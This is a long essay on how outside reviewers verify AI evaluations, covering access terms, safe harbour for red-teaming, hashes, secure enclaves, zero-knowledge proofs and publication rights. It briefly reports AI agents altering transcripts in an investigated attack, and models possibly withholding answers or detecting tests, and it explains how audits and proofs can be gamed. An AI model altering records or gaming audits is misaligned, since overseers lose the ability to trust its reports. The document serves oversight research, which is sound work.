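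Even with white-box access, an auditor could miss fairwashing, because a company could let the auditor inspect one model and serve customers another. The auditor would need some way to check that the two models are the same, whether by comparing their outputs or by a technical proof that also keeps the model secret.

### The terms that come with access

A reviewer can have deep access and still be unable to use it. Charnock and colleagues therefore propose three levels for tests of dangerous capabilities that combine access to the model with the information a developer supplies and the time it allows.

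| Level | The model | Information | Time | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, including versions without safety training and the model's written reasoning | System prompt, training topics, statements about internal tests, details of safeguards | At least 20 business days | Minor updates and low-risk models |
| AL2 | Adds fine-tuning, word probabilities and control over how the model picks words | Adds internal test methods and deployment settings | At least 20 business days | Large gains in ability |
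| AL3 | Adds activations and full access to safety filters | Adds full internal reports, transcripts and a breakdown of the training data | More than 20 business days | Models whose release depends on the result |

They match these levels to the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which requires signatories to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access. They interpret this as at least AL1, but accept that others could interpret it differently. They think developers could provide AL2 today. They base this on kinds of access that various developers have given at various times, so any single review may not have had all of them. As far as they knew in January 2026, no outside evaluator had tried white-box access on a closed frontier model.

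Even AL1 requires more access than some evaluators have received. Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4, and that Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. They argue that reviewers with three weeks or less can usually run existing tests but can't design new ones or repeat those that went wrong. A longer review delays the release, and the developer may keep changing the model in the meantime, so that the reviewer ends up testing a version nobody will use.

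The amount of testing a reviewer can do depends on query limits and computing budgets as well as time. A reviewer who wants to run 100 tasks six times each in five working days needs 120 attempts a day. If the developer allows only 40, the reviewer can run each task only twice. In the earlier example, two evaluators who each ran the same tasks six times could expect their scores to agree within about 2.5 percentage points. With two runs per task, they could expect agreement only within about 4.4 points. A contract that promises "full API access" without stating a limit could lead to either result.

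Access to a model's written reasoning helps reviewers interpret its failures. If the model gives a wrong answer, its reasoning may show whether it lacked the knowledge, chose to withhold the answer, or suspected a test. Charnock and colleagues include this reasoning in their lowest level of access.

A reviewer can also be given too little information to check. OpenAI once told METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. That is better than nothing, but neither METR nor its readers could learn from it what those results were.

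The parties also need to agree on how the developer may use the test questions, which a reviewer reveals by querying a closed model on the developer's servers. Casper and colleagues warn that a developer who knows the tests can change the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw. Training on the questions would also contaminate any later rerun. The contract should therefore bar such training and say which staff may read the questions. Since outsiders can't easily confirm that a developer has complied, the reviewer should also hold back some questions that nobody has sent to the model.

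### Researchers nobody invited

Many people who find flaws in AI systems have no contract with the developer and test through an ordinary account. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, warned that the leading companies' terms of service prohibited much of this work, including attempts to get round a model's safeguards. Researchers risked losing their accounts or being sued.

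OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney have reportedly suspended the accounts of people doing public-interest research, Midjourney most often. An artist who reported that Midjourney's image generator had a plagiarism problem was suspended repeatedly without warning or explanation. Researchers said such risks led people to study safer topics or share findings only with friends. These reports came from informal conversations among people who do this work, so we can't tell from them how many others gave up such research.

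Longpre and colleagues asked companies for two promises:

- **Legal safe harbour.** The company will not sue people who test its systems in good faith and follow its rules for reporting flaws.
- **Technical safe harbour.** The company will not close their accounts for it, or will at least offer an open appeals process and restore accounts it closed wrongly.

Each promise is weak without the other. For example, a researcher who can't be sued still can't finish a study if the company closes their account. Longpre and colleagues also insisted that the company shouldn't be the sole judge of whether a researcher acted in good faith, as Meta and Anthropic then were under their policies. They suggested letting universities or nonprofits vouch for researchers. A company's promise would not protect anyone from criminal charges, so they looked to governments for that protection.

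In response to the objection that criminals would claim to be researchers, Longpre and colleagues say that the protection would depend on conduct, judged afterwards. Someone who broke the law or ignored the reporting rules would lose the protection. Judging conduct afterwards works better for lawsuits than for account suspensions, because a company has to decide whether to suspend someone while the suspicious activity is going on.

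OpenAI extended its existing protection to academic research on model safety after reading an early draft by Longpre and colleagues, who still found the protection's scope unclear. A year later, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection.

In January 2026, HackerOne, which runs programmes for reporting security flaws, launched a standard promise that others can adopt (SiliconANGLE, *HackerOne launches Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor*, 2026). Companies that adopt it agree not to take legal action over good-faith AI research and to support researchers if someone else sues. HackerOne's wording limits the promise to the adopting company's own systems, so a shop whose chatbot runs on another developer's model can't authorise tests of that model.

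CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* found that OpenAI and Anthropic kept tighter control over outside research. OpenAI chooses the members of its testing network and assigns their work. In its disclosure policy, Anthropic expects researchers to do only what is needed to prove that a vulnerability exists, and to notify the company before publishing. It says it supports their right to publish and wants only to coordinate the timing.

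The rule about doing the minimum works badly for checking an evaluation, though it is sensible for an ordinary security flaw, where one successful break-in proves that the flaw exists. A researcher can show with one transcript that a safeguard can fail, but needs hundreds of attempts to find out how often it does.

### What the second reviewer needs

A second reviewer can often manage with less access than the first, because finding a problem is usually harder than confirming it. Suppose the first reviewer spends weeks with a model's internals and finds a prompt that defeats its safeguards. The second needs only the prompt, permission to use it and black-box access to the same version of the model. If the safeguards fail in 15 of 20 attempts, the second reviewer has confirmed the finding. If they never fail, the developer may have fixed the problem in the meantime.

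The opposite finding, that a model lacks a dangerous ability, is much harder to check. If the first reviewer fine-tuned the model and still couldn't get it to help with a weapon, a second reviewer with black-box access may see only refusals, which could come from a model that lacks the ability or from one that has it but was trained to refuse. The second reviewer needs at least the access the first one had, and preferably the time and freedom to try something the first one didn't.

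Checking a success rate takes about the same access as measuring it. Access to the system's internals would add precision but is rarely essential. To check a fairness gap, the second reviewer may not need the company's cooperation if enough applicants or customers share the decisions they received. That evidence may be better than the first reviewer's, since the company had no chance to prepare it for an audit.

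Findings based on a model's internals fall in between. If the first reviewer saved the activations, a second can recalculate a lie detector's score without access to the model. To find out whether the detector works on other kinds of lie, the second reviewer would have to run the model on new examples and see the activations from at least one layer. A reviewer who traced a bias to the training data could pass on the relevant extracts, but someone who wanted to know whether they were typical would need to search the rest of the data.

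More access from a company is least useful when the second reviewer suspects that the company tampered with the first review, because even a thousand more answers from the same audit interface could all be false in the same way. The reviewer would do better to start with a few dozen records from real users or from another company's logs.

The second reviewer's access also depends on what the first one negotiated. If the contract requires the first reviewer to destroy the records, or lets the developer retire the tested version the next day, even a simple finding may become impossible to check. The first reviewer can prevent this by asking at the start for permission to share the records with a qualified successor, and for the developer to keep the tested version available for a stated period.

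## Can a finding be checked when the model and the tests stay secret?

A developer and an evaluator may both have good reasons to keep things from each other. The developer doesn't want anyone to steal its model, and the evaluator doesn't want the developer to train on the test questions.

*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) calls this a mutual privacy problem. It arises when the evaluator and the developer each need something that the other wants to keep private.

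Developers protect the model's weights, which can cost tens of millions of dollars to train, and the design and training methods that competitors would like to copy. Training data may include users' personal information, and details of the safeguards could help attackers. Developers can also have less respectable motives for secrecy. Bucknall and colleagues point out that secrecy about training data can protect a company from copyright claims, and that vagueness about model versions would let it submit one model for testing and sell another.

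Evaluators keep their questions secret to keep them out of training data. Questions about weapons or hacking may also be dangerous to publish. Evaluators may have reason to hide the scoring method too, because a company that knows how a test works can game it. Volkswagen installed software that recognised the official emissions test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, and let the emission controls underperform at other times. An AI developer wouldn't need software to detect a test, since it usually knows when one is taking place and runs the servers.

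Evaluators normally send their questions to the developer's servers. Some developers offer to keep no logs, but Bucknall and colleagues doubt that an outsider could verify this. Google DeepMind staff write in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) that no-logging arrangements and contracts have long kept outside tests confidential. That may be true, but evaluators have had to take the companies' word for it. The makers of ARC-AGI, a reasoning test, didn't want to do that, so they tested OpenAI's o3 on a "semi-private" set of questions and withheld their fully private set.

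Developers may also be able to help evaluators if they can watch the tests. After METR (then called ARC) audited one of its models, Anthropic said it could have helped the auditors find more if it had known more about their approach. Bucknall and colleagues reply that the developer could provide much of that help by giving evaluators more access and information, although evaluators might then waste time rediscovering what the developer already knows.

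Four methods let someone check a finding without making everything public.

| Method | Who sees the model | Who sees the tests | Whom readers have to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second reviewer under confidentiality | The developer and the reviewer | The evaluator and the reviewer | The reviewer |
| Published hash | Whoever had it already | Whoever had them already | Whoever made the records |
| Attested hardware | The developer | The evaluator | The chip maker, and often the cloud company |
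| Zero-knowledge proof | The developer | Usually the developer too | Whoever supplied the data and the model |

### A second reviewer under confidentiality

The developer and the evaluator agree on a reviewer, a person or organisation that promises to keep their secrets. The reviewer reads the tests and logs, recalculates the results, reruns some of the tests if possible, and publishes a short statement of what they checked and whether they agree with the finding. Bucknall and colleagues suggest a neutral intermediary of this kind, who can see the whole evaluation.

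This is the only method on the list that lets a person judge whether the test questions were any good. The main difficulty is finding a suitable reviewer. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) argues that such reviewers are rarely practical because they need specialist knowledge, strong security and the trust of both sides. The developer also has to give up some control.

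When a second reviewer checks a finding but the evidence stays secret, readers have to rely on two people's word instead of one's. This is a real improvement if the reviewer was free to disagree, but a small one if the developer chose both the evaluator and the reviewer. Bucknall and colleagues propose that an accreditation body could vouch for evaluators whose work the public can't inspect.

### Publishing a hash

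A hash is a short code calculated from a file. Changing one letter of the file produces a completely different code, and with a good method nobody can find another file with the same code or reconstruct the file from its code. Publishing a hash therefore commits the publisher to the file's contents without revealing them.

An evaluator could use one like this:

1. Put the 100 tasks and the scoring code in a file, and add some random characters.
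2. Publish the file's hash before testing the model.
3. Run the test and publish the score.
4. Give the file to a second reviewer, who calculates the hash again and compares it with the published one.

If the hashes match, the evaluator didn't drop awkward tasks or change the scoring after seeing the result. The random characters matter when the contents are easy to guess. Without them, anyone could hash the words "pass" and "fail" to find out which one was sealed.

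Hashing takes almost no effort, but the evaluator has to keep the original file, because nobody can recover it from the hash. A dishonest evaluator could publish hashes of ten versions of the test and later reveal only the most convenient one, so readers need to know how many hashes the evaluator published.

#### An example with 1,300 transcripts

Suppose a developer has 1,300 transcripts, about as many as in the Hugging Face investigation. It publishes a hash of each, but someone at the company removes embarrassing passages from 26 of the copies before the first reviewer receives them. The company later lets a second reviewer pick only 100 of the first reviewer's copies at random and compare them with the published hashes.

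Since 2% of the 1,300 copies are false, a second reviewer who checks a random sample of 100 has about an 88% chance of finding at least one false copy. A sample of about 140 would raise this to 95%. But if the company had edited only one transcript, a sample of 100 would have less than an 8% chance of including it. A computer could compare all 1,300 in seconds, so sampling makes sense only if confidentiality limits how many the reviewer may handle.

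The second reviewer should work from the first reviewer's copies of the transcripts. If the second reviewer asks the company for them again, the company can hand over the originals, and every hash will match even if the first reviewer was given altered copies.

If someone edits the 26 transcripts before the company calculates the hashes, the published hashes will match the edited versions, and the second reviewer will detect no changes even after comparing all 1,300. In the Hugging Face case, agents had already altered the transcripts when OpenAI collected them, so hashes made at that point would have matched the false entries too. To guard against this, a developer would have to hash each entry as the system produces it, on a machine that the agents can't reach.

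### Hardware that reports what it ran

A secure enclave is a sealed-off part of a computer with encrypted memory, which even the computer's owner is not supposed to be able to read. The chip can also issue an attestation, a signed statement of which software the enclave loaded. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, describe how to run an audit in one:

1. The enclave starts from published software and creates an encryption key. The chip signs the key together with a hash of the software.
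2. The developer and the auditor check the signature and compare the hash with that of the software they approved.
3. The developer encrypts the model, and the auditor encrypts the questions and scoring code, so that only the enclave can open them.
4. The enclave runs the test and releases a single overall result.
5. A public log receives a signed statement linking the result to hashes of the model, the code and the questions.

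The company can later serve customers from an enclave that stops if the model's hash differs from that of the audited model. This would address the earlier concern that a company might give auditors one model and customers another, but only for companies that agree to run their service this way.

Schnabl and colleagues tried the method on Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small open model, using ordinary processors at Amazon. It produced about two tokens a second, compared with 202 on a graphics processor (GPU) without an enclave. According to their table, 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave, about 48 times the $0.12 they cost on the GPU. Their headline figure of 21.7 compares the GPU with an ordinary processor outside an enclave. They expect an enclave on a suitable GPU to reduce the overhead to as little as five times.

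They also had to compress the model to fit it into memory. The compressed version scored 51.4% on a test of general knowledge, while the uncompressed version on the GPU scored 58.9%. The enclave can prove that the small version came from the large one, but a buyer of the large version would still be given the small version's score.

Everyone involved has to trust the maker of the hardware, and researchers have repeatedly found ways to attack enclaves. Running the audit on several makers' hardware would make a false result harder to produce, but the secrets would then leak if any one of the enclaves failed.

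#### From GPT-2 to Gemini

OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds privacy software, first tried this between two organisations in 2024, as Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues describe in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*. The trial used GPT-2, an old public model, in place of Anthropic's models, and five rows of a public biology dataset in place of the UK AI Safety Institute's tests, so nothing in it was really secret. The process took 28 minutes. Moving the files and running the test took 71 seconds, and people spent the rest agreeing on what to run, even though they were all on the same call.

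In summer 2026 the partners ran evaluations with material that was actually secret. AVERI, an auditing institute founded by Miles Brundage, tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on unpublished safety prompts from MLCommons, a group that makes benchmarks. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test with its own prompts. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that the evaluators couldn't see the model's weights and Google couldn't see the prompts or the responses.

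Both sides also wanted to hide some of their code, which made it harder for each to approve what the other would run. The technical report *Double Blind Evals* (2026) describes a setup that lets each party upload code with parts blacked out, and offer a fake model or benchmark for the other side to practise on. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) explains that the blacked-out parts may use only approved functions that can't reach the network. An evaluator can then accept those parts without reading them, because they can't send the questions out.

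The pilot didn't fully follow this design, and MINT Research lists several gaps that the technical report acknowledges. AVERI agreed to go ahead although some of Google's code could be neither inspected nor limited to approved functions. Google's own services signed and verified the attestation, and outsiders can't rebuild the enclave's operating system to confirm that it matches the published source. AVERI therefore had to trust Google to some extent not to read its test prompts, although Isaac and colleagues write without qualification that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". The prompts were still much better protected than usual, because Google would have had to subvert its own security system to read them, rather than just open a log.

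Computing overhead was low this time, at less than 5% according to NVIDIA's measurements of the chip. Most of the expense came from legal agreements and code review. The model fitted on a single GPU, and the partners have not yet tried the larger clusters that bigger models need.

AVERI graded the answers and gave Google a confidential report. The pilot showed that the method can work on a commercial model, but because nobody published a score, it produced no public finding to check. Google couldn't easily dispute a grade either, since it hadn't seen the answers, though a second reviewer with access to AVERI's copies of them could.

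### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof is a piece of mathematics that convinces others that a calculation was done correctly without showing them its private inputs. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues built an auditing system on such proofs, called ZkAudit:

1. The developer publishes hashes of its training data.
2. It trains the model and proves that each step followed the stated method on that data.
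3. It publishes a hash of the finished weights.
4. An auditor sends a question in the form of a program, for example one that looks for a copyrighted picture in the training data.
5. The developer runs the program on the sealed data and weights, and publishes the answer with a proof.

Anyone can check a proof in about a hundredth of a second, without special hardware or a trusted reviewer. Most of the cost is in producing the proof. In experiments on small models that classify images or recommend films, it cost $0.42 to estimate whether a film had been ranked unfairly low to within five percentage points, and $10.59 to within one. Searching about 1,000 training images for copyrighted pictures cost $108. It cost $8,456 to find out how recommendations would change if the model were trained differently, because the developer had to train the model twice and prove both runs.

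Large language models are much harder, but the time needed has fallen quickly. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured an earlier system, zkLLM, at 388 seconds for one run of a model with seven billion parameters. *Sable* (2026) gives times for a 32-billion-parameter model equivalent to roughly 15 to 24 seconds per 1,000 tokens. Per parameter and token, that is 40 to 64 times faster than zkLLM, partly because of better hardware. Sable doesn't yet hide the weights, but its paper cites another system, FlashProve, that hides them at a similar speed for a much larger model. Only part of that model is active for each token.

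These speeds could be good enough for short questions and answers, but agents' transcripts can run to millions of tokens. At Sable's rate, proving one million tokens would take four to seven hours, and probably longer because the time per token rises as the text grows.

Checking only part of the calculation is faster. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* describes a method that seals a whole run in about six thousandths of a second, then opens one path through the network for inspection. However, the checker sees the weights along that path. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) applied proofs of sampled layers to a model with 70 billion parameters, though only in a single run.

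The main drawback for evaluators is that the developer carries out the audit and so sees the questions, a criticism Bucknall and colleagues make of ZkAudit and similar proposals. An evaluator can limit the damage by revealing the questions only after the developer has published a hash of the model's weights. The developer then can't train that model on the questions, but the evaluator will need new ones for the next model.

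### What a valid proof leaves open

In *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) built a model that passed a cryptographic audit with over 99% accuracy but scored less than 30% on fresh examples of the same kind. The proof was valid, even though the researchers had chosen the training data so that the model would behave well on the audit's examples and badly elsewhere. Many existing schemes certify only how a model performs on one fixed set of examples. In *AudiFair*, Masserova, Kulkarni and colleagues (2026) likewise warn that some earlier fairness-auditing schemes let dishonest companies pass.

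Luck and colleagues offer a design that they prove resists such attacks. The order of events matters because a developer who seals the model before the evaluator draws fresh questions at random can't prepare the model for those particular questions. This protects the result for questions of that kind, but it doesn't show that they are the right questions to ask.

Hashes, attestations and proofs show that a stated calculation used stated inputs, but they can't show that the inputs were complete. For example, matching hashes for the Hugging Face investigators' first 285 or so transcripts would have revealed nothing about the activity missing from them.

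An attestation may establish that a model with a certain hash scored 60%, but customers can't tell whether they are using that model unless their service is attested too. Better cryptography would not have helped with τ-Bench Airline either, because an enclave would have certified its misleading scores. Someone would still have had to read the tasks to find the faulty ones.

### What evaluators should keep back

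If outsiders find most of the faults in a test by reading it, evaluators need a good reason to keep the test secret. ISED wants openness by default, with exceptions for three kinds of material.

| Material | Danger of publishing it | What to do instead |
|---|---|---|
| Questions and answers about weapons or cyberattacks | They could help someone carry out an attack | Explain how the set was made and validated, perhaps with invented examples, and show the originals only to vetted people who need them |
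| Successful ways round a model's safeguards | Attackers could copy them | Send the details securely to the developer or a government institute, and describe the test in general terms to everyone else |
| Ordinary test questions | Developers could train on them | Publish some and keep the rest for later tests |

Under ISED's approach, a report on a biology test could leave out every question and still describe what risk the test addressed, how people or models graded the answers, which model version and settings the evaluator used, how uncertain the score was, and what connection the evaluator had with the developer. These details would not help anyone make a weapon, so readers should ask why if an evaluator calls them too sensitive to publish.

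It is less clear how many ordinary questions to hold back. ISED notes that evaluators disagree, but argues that the share must be large because a developer can use the published questions to generate many similar ones for training. A large enough set of hidden questions can also reveal contamination, but the 50 problems held back in FrontierMath are too few for this.

ISED suggests that impartial outside organisations, such as the government institutes, look after the hidden questions. These organisations could also let a second reviewer read the questions, since a hidden test with faulty answers could otherwise stay in use for years.

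## Who decides what the public sees of a review?

Even when a reviewer has full access, keeps good records and reaches a sound conclusion, the public may never read it. The publication terms in the reviewer's contract largely determine whether readers could notice selective reporting, in which only the good results are published.

### Publication terms

A contract may combine several of the terms below.

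| Term | What the developer can do | What readers can still notice |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer publishes freely | Reply afterwards | Everything except what the reviewer chose to leave out |
| Accuracy check | Point out errors, which the reviewer decides whether to correct | Softened wording, but only if the reviewer publishes both versions or lists the changes |
| Redaction | Remove certain material, such as trade secrets or security details | That something is missing, if the report marks the gaps, but not whether it was unfavourable |
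| Delay | Postpone publication | The length of the wait, if the report says when the reviewer finished |
| Veto | Block the whole report | Nothing, unless someone announced the review beforehand |
| Developer publishes | Choose which findings to quote, and how | Nothing, unless the reviewer may contradict the developer in public |

When a developer vetoes a report, the public can't tell that the review took place. Suppose an evaluator completes ten reviews for a developer, and four find serious problems. If the developer blocks three of those four, readers see seven reviews, only one of them unfavourable. They will think that about one review in seven finds a serious problem, when the true figure is four in ten. If each review were entered in a public list before the work started, readers could see that three were missing. They couldn't tell why, because a review can also end when a developer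 abandons a model.

If a company can veto a review, the reviewers can at least disclose that. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was written on METR's behalf, using only Anthropic's internal version of the report. The reviewers state at the top that Anthropic could block the review or redact any part. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers made minor changes after its comments but kept all their conclusions. Readers who believe this know that the review has no hidden cuts. They still can't tell whether the veto made the reviewers more cautious as they wrote, or whether Anthropic has blocked anyone else's work.

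Accuracy checks by the company are useful because reviewers make mistakes and the company knows its own systems. But its comments can move from facts to tone, as happened in the investigation of the Hugging Face attack.

Delay matters most when a finding is a warning. On 5 November 2026, METR published its view that the models Anthropic had sixteen weeks earlier, on 15 July, might already have crossed an early warning threshold for automated research. METR needed time to do the work, so the gap is not evidence that Anthropic held anything back, but a reader who wanted to object in July had no evidence to base an objection on.

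If only the developer publishes, readers depend on its choice of what to quote. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has conceded that in the company's own safety reports, which run to hundreds of pages, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

### Embedded evaluators

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei committed Anthropic to embedding a team of outside evaluators in the company, with ongoing access similar to an employee's. They would check whether the company follows its safety practices, report incidents, and help assess both how it trains models and the finished models. He compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks.

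The comparison between embedded evaluators and bank supervisors leaves out a difference in legal powers. A bank supervisor works for a regulator that has such powers, and can act on a finding that the public never sees. An evaluator invited by the company has none, so if the company ignores a warning, the evaluator's main recourse is to publish it. Limits on publication therefore weaken embedded evaluators more than they weaken bank supervisors.

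On 18 September, Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator (*Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, 2026). Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the work, which includes attacking models to find weaknesses, assessing their alignment and testing their safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for such work. Embedded evaluators can observe a model during training, follow the decisions about its release and talk to staff. Anthropic acknowledged that no standards yet existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report their findings.

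Anthropic pays for the work directly, although it would prefer pooled or government funding, which doesn't exist yet. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, adds that Accenture is the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Because Accenture is a customer, its reviews are not third-party reviews in the sense used here. A large customer has its own reasons to want safe models, but it may be reluctant to publish something that embarrasses a supplier its business depends on.

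In October Anthropic gave similar access to METR. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic promised that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments and said that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), on the French technology site Clubic, stressed that six METR staff could publish their conclusions without a company veto. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) stressed that Anthropic could still require METR to redact certain sensitive findings. Both accounts are right, because a company can give up its veto and keep its right to redact. Readers will then learn the conclusion but perhaps not the reasons for it.

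Embedded evaluators learn more than ordinary outside testers but can usually publish less of what they learn. A tester who runs 100 tasks on a public model can publish the tasks and logs, and anyone with an account can run them again. An evaluator who spends a month reading internal messages and interviewing engineers can answer questions that tasks can't, such as whether the company follows its own rules. But outsiders can't repeat the interviews or read the messages, which stay with the company. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, told TechCrunch that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access, according to EconoTimes.

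### The dispute over publication rights

In September, Amodei said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and a few days later OpenAI promised them "editorial independence". But two days before the METR announcement, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that both companies had privately sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people familiar with the talks. *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) reports that, until at least 5 October, the companies wanted strict control. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed.

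The companies' main fear was that evaluators embedded with them would take secrets to a rival. To prevent this, they discussed having their own staff watch the evaluators and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. But staff may speak less frankly to an evaluator if a colleague is watching. The ban would protect secrets but make it harder for one person to compare how two companies handle the same risk.

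Anthropic's second stated reason for confidentiality is that some of the information could help malicious actors. The company therefore lets evaluators see the material and has them share evidence and reasoned conclusions with the public.

Evaluators object that a company's most valuable secrets are often the evidence needed to judge risk. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that this overlap leads to arguments and redactions. Suppose a developer has found a way for AI to do most of its research. Competitors would want to know how, and anyone worried about AI improving itself too fast would need to know whether it works. A rule that protects all commercially valuable information would remove this evidence. But publishing the method could help other developers speed up, so even a reader who cares only about safety might want some of it kept secret.

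Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before decide their own methods, findings and publications, but that it keeps a right to review and approve reports by new ones while they learn how its models work. This could apply to Accenture, which Anthropic had appointed only the month before. The right of approval lets Anthropic veto reports by the evaluators readers know least about. An accuracy check would catch mistakes without giving it that power, even if new evaluators make more of them, as Anthropic could reasonably argue.

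OpenAI said that it doesn't seek to approve whole reports. It usually removes confidential details, and evaluators can say when it has made large cuts. This fits what it wrote on 22 September. According to Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026), it supported editorial autonomy for evaluators but insisted on protection for its intellectual property. How much independence this leaves evaluators depends on who decides what counts as confidential.

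Reuters also reported experts' concern that the companies choose their own reviewers. A company that can pick its evaluators has less need of a veto, since it can stop inviting the ones it dislikes. Some experts warned that, without standards or legislation, developers could dictate how others examine them. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026) describes a September letter in which critics had already tried to get terms agreed. The letter, backed by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, set conditions for embedding evaluators in the two companies.

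Amodei has since called for legislation on frontier AI, with embedded evaluators as one of five principles (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026). If a law also set the terms of publication, evaluators would no longer have to negotiate them with the company they are about to examine.

### An outsider who reads the unredacted text

An outside reviewer who has read the full report can judge redactions that readers can't judge for themselves. Suppose a report rests on five pieces of evidence, three worrying and two reassuring, and the developer removes two of the worrying ones as trade secrets. Readers now see one worrying item and two reassuring ones. If the reviewer states that two items are missing, readers know that the balance may be wrong. If the reviewer adds that the conclusion depends on the missing items, readers know that they can't check it from the public text. If the reviewer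 is also allowed to say whether those items are worrying or reassuring, readers can recover most of the lost information without learning any secrets.

METR first did this kind of work for Anthropic in October 2025, when it reviewed the company's report arguing that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared both the redacted and unredacted drafts, along with other material, so METR could see what the public would miss. METR also obtained further non-public evidence and interviewed an Anthropic employee to check many of the company's claims. Both the report and the review changed during the process, and METR ultimately agreed with Anthropic's assessment.

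For a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, METR published two dated versions of its review, one for each draft of Anthropic's report that it had seen, with an appendix on how they differed. The second version, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), is from March and has a section on the redactions. Publishing both versions is an easy way to show readers how a text changed while the two sides were talking. With only the final version, readers would have to trust the reviewer that nothing important had been removed.

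METR did the same in May when it reviewed Anthropic's February report on the risks of automated research. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists the non-public evidence behind its conclusions. METR had seen five passages that Anthropic cut from the public report and a draft of an internal review, and Anthropic had answered more than two dozen of its questions. METR also tried to mark each place where its conclusions drew on non-public evidence, so readers could tell which parts of the argument they could follow for themselves.

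#### When the developer redacts the reviewer

In these earlier cases, METR mainly checked what Anthropic had cut from its own report. In November 2026, Anthropic made cuts to a report by METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how much AI is speeding up research at the company. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could accelerate other developers.

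METR secured the right to say whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. It used this right fully in its assessment, which includes a table of the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss. METR states that it has described every redaction that mattered to its conclusions. Some of these descriptions are vague because clearer ones would have revealed the redacted information.

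This is about as honest as a heavily redacted report can be, but readers still can't trace its conclusions to the evidence or recalculate anything. The loss is greater than usual here because, as METR acknowledges, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers on both sides were very unsure what to make of it. Another expert might have interpreted the same material differently, but the redactions prevent anyone outside from trying. An evaluator with no stake in the outcome could check METR's reading as METR checked Anthropic's, but only if Anthropic let that evaluator see the evidence too.

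There is some evidence that METR was free to disagree. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) was published on the same day, under the same redaction terms. It agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but it also included the less welcome finding about the early warning threshold, which a company determined to keep bad news out of the review would probably have tried to remove first.

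#### What the reviewer leaves out

A reviewer can also withhold information without redacting anything. In May 2026 METR published its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot assessment covering several companies. METR says it tried not to invite striking comparisons between them on capabilities or safety. That may have helped persuade companies to take part, but comparisons would have been the most useful part of the report for a customer or regulator who wanted to know which company was the most careful. METR stood by its claims and called the pilot an excellent step forward, but said future assessments need clearer standards for what companies must disclose to the assessor and the public.

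A reader who commented on the report thought its most important part might be a footnote. By this reader's account, METR acknowledged there that companies could leave the process silently at any time, and that it had set a "relatively high bar" for contesting redactions. If a company could see that its assessment was going badly, it could in effect veto publication by withdrawing. The published report would cover only the companies that stayed, and nobody outside would know that another had started. METR could remove this doubt in future by naming every participant at the start.

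### Government reviews that outsiders cannot read

Governments could avoid some of these problems because they don't depend on a developer's goodwill in the same way as a nonprofit. But a government can also withhold its findings. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, reportedly received an order in June 2026 to pause its public reports. If testing continues during such a pause, officials can still act on the results, but outsiders can't see them or judge whether the tests were good.

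The White House also withheld its August 2026 voluntary framework for AI security reviews from the public. *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reported in September that more than two dozen organisations from the left and the right had written to ask for its release. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) quotes their warning that a lack of accountability over such a critical technology "would likely lead to a loss of public trust".

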